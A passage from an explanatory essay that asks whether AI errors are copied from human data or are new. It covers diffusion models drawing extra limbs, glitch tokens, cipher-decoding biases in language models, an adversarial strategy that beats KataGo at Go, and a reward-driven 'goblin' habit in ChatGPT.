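
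Kamb and Ganguli's explanation starts from the design of convolutional networks. Such a network changes each pixel based mainly on the pixels nearby, and treats a patch much the same wherever it is in the image. Kamb and Ganguli worked out mathematically what the best possible model would do under these two restrictions. For each pixel, it would compare the surrounding patch with patches from anywhere in the training images, and move the pixel's value towards the values at the centres of the best matches. Distant parts of the picture can follow different training images, so the result is a mosaic of patches that fit together locally.

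The paper's smallest example has two training images, one completely black and one completely white. An ideal diffusion model could produce only those two. A model limited to 3 × 3 patches produces a huge number of pictures with both black and white areas. In each, every pixel has the colour of the majority of its patch, so the picture looks right close up, although no training image mixed the colours.

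Real networks use information from large areas of the picture early in generation and from small areas later. In the networks that Kamb and Ganguli trained, these areas were less than about five pixels across towards the end. Two parts of a picture may then each develop into a trouser leg without any information about how many legs the picture already has.

They tested the theory by giving it the same starting noise as a trained network and comparing the two finished pictures. They measured the match by r², which is 1 when the pictures agree perfectly. Across four collections of small images (digits, clothes, everyday objects and faces), the typical r² was about 0.9 or higher. They had to fit only the size of the patches at each stage to the networks; the rest follows from the training images. The trained networks drew trousers with three legs, tops with three arms and shoes with two toes,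 and the theory produced the same faulty garments from the same noise.

That is unusually strong evidence for an explanation of an error, because the study predicts individual mistakes before the network makes them. Most studies in this field show only that a cause could produce a type of mistake. The network draws a third leg because the other two are outside its narrow window. A narrow window also caused the trigram model to confuse "his" and "her".

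The theory applies less well to larger generators. Most of these also use attention, which lets distant parts of an image influence one another. For one network with attention, the typical r² was 0.77, well above the 0.48 for a model that can only copy training images, but this leaves a good deal unexplained. The network often seemed to form a coherent object from the mosaic that the theory predicted. Kamb and Ganguli did not test hands, so applying their result to fingers is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

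The two explanations are compatible, and I suspect both are partly right. Patches cannot explain the blended numbers, because a single number has no neighbouring pixels, and blending alone does not obviously predict which pair of trousers will get a third leg. Either could explain the doubled squares. When Fu and colleagues made a model draw a simple outline mask of the hand along with the photograph, wrong finger counts fell from 13–16% to 10–11%, which suggests that a missing view of the whole contributes to these errors.

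In all these experiments the error is absent from the training images, so the model cannot have inherited it. If the error is defined as drawing the wrong number of fingers, it is convergent, because young children often make it too. But people who can paint skin, nails and shadows almost perfectly hardly ever add a sixth finger by accident. If the error is defined more narrowly, as getting every part right but the number of parts wrong, then extra fingers and three-legged trousers are good candidates for novel errors.

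### Current image generators

Image generators have become better at drawing hands, but they still draw extra fingers or leave some out. *HandEval* (2025) describes these errors as frequent even in images from Stable Diffusion, DALL·E and Midjourney. *MagicMirror* (2025), a benchmark for all kinds of visible flaws, finds that newer generators generally produce fewer of them, with OpenAI's GPT-image-1 and the open model FLUX.1-dev scoring highest overall. *Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (May 2026) still shows extra and missing fingers in the output of generators without special training. None of these studies measures how often the leading generators of late 2026 draw a faulty hand.

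The 2026 study also describes a method that trains a generator on pairs of images, one with correct anatomy and one with deliberately damaged anatomy, to prefer the correct one. This substantially reduced anatomical errors on new prompts, which fits Kalavasis and colleagues' proofs about the value of negative examples.

Image generators also miscount things other than body parts. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Text-to-Image Models for Generating Visual Representations in Early Arithmetic* (2026) examines pictures for teaching children to add, which must show the right number of objects. In a sample of 208 pictures from four generators, wrong quantities were the main fault. Of the sampled pictures, 81% of Bagel's and 71% of FLUX.1-dev's had large miscounts, whereas 58% of GPT-Image-1's were near misses. People also make mistakes of one or so in crowded pictures.

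Inherited errors are harder to rule out in generators trained on the web, because their training images may include children's drawings, cartoon characters with four fingers and, increasingly, pictures by older generators. Fu and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium responded to changes in the number of steps much as their own hand model did, which suggests that the cause is at least partly the same. But generators can also pass such errors on to later models. When Aithal and colleagues trained models on the output of earlier ones, the share of pictures with a doubled shape grew rapidly with each generation.

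## Failures seen in use and in systems trained without human examples

Investigators can control the training data of small models, but people rarely use these models for real tasks. Reports of failures in use come from large models doing such tasks, and they include failures that no researcher would have thought to test for. However, developers seldom publish their training data, so a report alone rarely shows whether a model copied its mistake from that data. Reports are also a poor sample, because people are more likely to post a screenshot when a chatbot insults them than when it gets a date wrong by a year. This can make the strangest errors look more common than they are. Reports are most useful when someone has found the cause of the failure.

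### Tokens that a model never learned

In early 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins asked ChatGPT to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", and it answered "distribute". It repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182". When they asked an older GPT-3 model to repeat "StreamerBot", it replied "You're a jerk."

They had come across these strings while grouping tokens by their embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside a model, and training adjusts it along with the other weights. Each strange string was a single token whose embedding was unusually close to the average embedding of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary.

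Developers settle the vocabulary before they train the model. A program starts with very short units and repeatedly joins neighbouring ones that often occur together in a sample of text, so a string that is common in the sample can get its own token. Readers of the original post, *SolidGoldMagikarp plus prompt generation*, traced several of the strings to a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. " SolidGoldMagikarp" and " TheNitromeFan" were usernames there. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that the user who was probably the source of another such token, " davidjl", had posted 163,477 times. The readers' best guess is that the vocabulary sample included these comments, but the developers later filtered them out of the training text.

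This would cause two problems:

- **Reading the token.** A model with a separate embedding table for its input adjusts a token's embedding usefully only when the token occurs in the text. The embedding of an absent token stays more or less arbitrary, and the rest of the network never learns what to do with it.
- **Writing the token.** At every point in the training text, the correct next token is a different one. Training therefore keeps lowering the probability of the absent token, and the model learns never to write it.

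A request to repeat the string runs into both problems at once.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) reports such "glitch tokens" in many models and also attributes them to the mismatch between building the vocabulary and training the model. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) likewise attributes them to too few occurrences in the training text. Some of the tokens may be very rare rather than absent. One reader noticed that ChatGPT sometimes treated the usernames as numbers, which would make sense if its training data had included a few of them from the counting forum.

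In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that the token itself causes the failure. They replaced each glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell exactly the same text, without changing the model's weights. The best replacements their search found fixed an average of 85% of the glitch tokens in ten open models. If the models had failed because the words were obscure or the request was confusing, changing only the tokens should not have helped.

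Tang and colleagues define a glitch token broadly, as one that a model cannot repeat, spell or measure in characters. The share of the vocabulary that a model fails to repeat ranges from 6.8% in Qwen3.8-27B to 9.6% in an older Mistral model. These shares are surprisingly high, but most of the tokens are probably not like " SolidGoldMagikarp". Rumbelow and Watkins had already sorted 374 problem tokens into about 133 "truly weird" ones and 241 that were "merely confused". The second group includes fragments such as "ignty", which ChatGPT repeated as "sovereignty". These fragments are common in ordinary text, but they nearly always appear inside a longer word.

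Glitch tokens can also affect ordinary questions. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library. When the space was removed, the name became a glitch token, and the model described a game about building forts. They also cite user reports of glitches in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

Completing "ignty" to "sovereignty" is an understandable slip that a hurried reader might also make. Answering "distribute" is less like a human error, because a person can copy an unfamiliar word letter by letter, whereas the model receives it as one token with no letters in it. If the error is described as replacing an unfamiliar string with an unrelated word when asked to copy it, people with normal reading don't seem to make it, and it is hard to imagine web pages that would teach it. The error is probably novel, and unlike most errors seen in use,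 it has a known cause. The insult is a less clear case, because people often call each other jerks on the web. The model may have learned the reply from them, even though it gave that reply for a reason no person would have.

### Likely answers and unlikely ones

Models also make odd mistakes with text they can read. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Embers of Autoregression* that a model trained to predict text will be more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task does not depend on likelihood. One of their tests was the shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". Decoding moves every letter back by the same number of places, whatever the message is.

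They explain the effect with Bayes' rule:

P(answer, given the coded text) ∝ P(coded text, given the answer) × P(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the code, and the second how likely it is as ordinary text. For someone who knows the cipher perfectly, "bjy" cannot mean "own", so the second factor makes no difference. But a model that has only partly learned the cipher might rate "owl" as only 50 times as good a fit for "bjy" as "own". If "a bridge of their own" is 1,000 times as likely in English as "a bridge of their owl", the model will give "own" 20 times the probability of "owl".

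GPT-4 made this mistake. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences and changed one word in each to a similar but unlikely one. When decoding these sentences, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both produced the likely word more often than the actual one. For example, a plan to collaborate with "otters" became a plan to collaborate with "others". On whole sentences encoded with a shift of 13, GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the answer was likely text and 13% of the time when it was unlikely.

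GPT-4 also did better on more common tasks. The most common cipher shifts on the web are 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It converted Celsius to Fahrenheit (multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32) correctly 33% of the time, but never got the answer right when told to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

When GPT-4 was asked to decode messages with unfamiliar shifts, its output was sometimes unrelated to the coded text. For one message with a shift of 10, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. For a message with a shift of 2 that read "This decision was influenced by the political climate", it produced a sentence about decryption and programming languages, apparently because the instructions had mentioned ciphers.

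People also tend to see the word they expect, which makes proofreading hard, so reading "owl" as "own" is probably a convergent error if it isn't an inherited one. But anyone who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 can undo a shift of 2, perhaps slowly, and seems unlikely to write a well-known passage from Shakespeare instead because the procedure is unfamiliar. The web may contain a few botched decodings, but the error can be explained without them, because training on correct text already makes a model likely to produce famous quotations.

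OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in 2024, was an early test of whether training a model to reason removes this effect. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 decoded 92% of messages when the answer was most likely and 47% when it was least likely. It also generated more reasoning tokens for unlikely answers. But o1 did nearly as well on rare tasks as on common ones. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost perfectly, which GPT-4 had managed only 3% of the time. The gap between rare and common tasks returned when McCoy and colleagues made sorting and decoding harder.

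*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025) reports a similar result with GPT-4o, obtained in December 2024 using 25 English texts and 25 texts of nonsense words.

| Shift | Decoding English | Decoding nonsense | Encoding English | Encoding nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% | 64% | 4% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% | 0% | 4% |

Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised how some English words look in the common cipher. That could explain part of the first row, but it less naturally explains the English advantage at shifts of 6 and 9, where memorised examples should be scarcer. A preference for likely text would help at all three shifts. Nonsense words also split into more unusual tokens, which may make them harder for a model to handle.

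The effect also appears outside ciphers. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) tested models on questions about how often different outcomes occurred, such as which was most frequent. Swapping the outcomes' labels while keeping the same set of counts could noticeably change a model's accuracy, especially in smaller models.

These models are all old now, and their low scores no longer describe what AI can do. The leading models of late 2026 can write and run a short program to undo a shift cipher. That doesn't show whether they still lean towards likely answers when they work without a program. A model could be right nearly every time and still lean that way in its few remaining errors.

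### Whether errors cluster, and how sure models are

The errors in these cases cluster on particular inputs, so they poorly fit the first half of Schneier and Sanders's description of model errors as scattered and made with full confidence. GPT-4o's mistakes were concentrated in nonsense words and uncommon shifts, and glitch tokens fail while neighbouring entries in the vocabulary work normally. Tang and colleagues could therefore list the failing tokens in advance and repair them one by one.

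But these clusters depend on how common something is in the training text or how the tokenizer divides it, not on which subjects people find difficult. A user who sees a model decode one cipher and fail on the next has no obvious way to tell why the second was harder for the model. Errors that seem random to users may therefore be predictable to someone who knows the model's training text and vocabulary.

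The evidence on confidence is weaker. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) had models rate videos on a scale from 1 to 5 and measured confidence by the probability a model gave to its chosen rating. With reasoning switched on, three models nearly always gave their choice a probability close to 1. This may not show overconfidence, even though such ratings are partly a matter of opinion, because the models wrote out their reasoning before giving the rating. If the reasoning ends by choosing a 4, the next token will almost certainly be "4", however doubtful the reasoning was. Some models without reasoning spread their probability more evenly.

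Other measures show that models respond to uncertainty. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) asked models and people to judge how likely various conclusions were. Models reasoned for longer when people's judgements varied more, with a correlation of up to 0.50. The length of their reasoning was less closely correlated with how long people took to respond, at 0.25 or less. Like o1's extra reasoning on unlikely answers, this suggests that the length of a model's reasoning carries some information about difficulty, even when its final answer sounds certain. None of these studies directly compares a current model's stated confidence with how often it is right, which would be needed to show that the model is overconfident.

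### A blind spot in Go

All the language models above learned from human writing, so human data could have contributed to any of their errors. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned by playing against itself instead of copying human games. It is far stronger than any person, yet it has lost to a strategy that a competent amateur can follow.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In this plan, the opponent gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the opponent's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it.

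Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found this weakness by training a second program to beat KataGo. The attack could still succeed when KataGo's search made up to 10 million visits to positions before each move, so more search did not reliably prevent it. A Go expert on the team then learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help, which shows that the weakness was not limited to one set of weights.

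KataGo's developers added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that retrained attackers still won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. After a further round of training, a new attacker won 56% against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo had 16 times as much search. This attacker made the ring larger and more oblong, which suggests that KataGo had learned to recognise particular rings better than the general danger. The extra training still helped, since this attacker won less often than the original attack did against the undefended program.

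Human players can handle these positions easily, according to the same work. Beginners lose large groups by failing to notice an encirclement, so under a broad rule the mistake is a human one. Under a narrower rule, "misjudges a surrounded group when it forms a ring, while reading other groups at superhuman strength", it is very probably new. KataGo cannot have learned it from human games, but its training data did contain mistakes, because they came from earlier versions of KataGo. If those versions rarely built such rings, or if both sides misjudged them, self-play did little to correct the error.

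KataGo's mistake is only weak evidence that human-like errors come from human data. The program had no such data and its mistake was inhuman, but the attacker looked for whatever would beat it, not for a typical mistake. Nobody in these studies counted how many of KataGo's ordinary errors resemble those of strong players. Human data also don't prevent inhuman errors, since the image classifiers that called a visible bear a truck had learned from labels that people supplied. A fairer test would be to train the same network once on human games and once by self-play, then compare both versions with people on the same positions.

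### Errors that come from rewards

In reward-based post-training, language models learn from their own scored answers as well as from human writing. If an irrelevant feature slightly raises an answer's score, training can make that feature more common. For example, if a phrase appears in one answer in 10,000 and each round of training raises its odds by 5%, it will appear in about one answer in 77 after 100 rounds.

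OpenAI documented a case like this in *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026), which reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1, mostly in metaphors, and rose again with GPT-5.4. The "Nerdy" personality, which users could select at the time, accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins, or nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

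The instructions for this personality asked for playful language, which explains some of the mentions of goblins. To find what else caused them, OpenAI compared answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers that mentioned them higher.

The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion during training. OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and describes a loop in which a model's rewarded answers become training examples that reinforce the habit. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also increased, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

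"Error" here means something like using a creature metaphor where nothing calls for one, since a goblin metaphor isn't false. People have pet phrases too, and probably repeat a joke more often after it gets a laugh. The base model's training data must have included human writing about goblins, so the reward turned an occasional figure of speech into a systematic fault rather than introducing the word or the metaphor. OpenAI's account does not compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the reward, which would have shown how much of the increase the reward caused.

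In the earlier models, the fault came largely from the reward. GPT-5.5 could also learn it from fine-tuning examples that contained the creatures, so for that model the fault was partly a machine-made error already in the data. OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to limit mentions of goblins.
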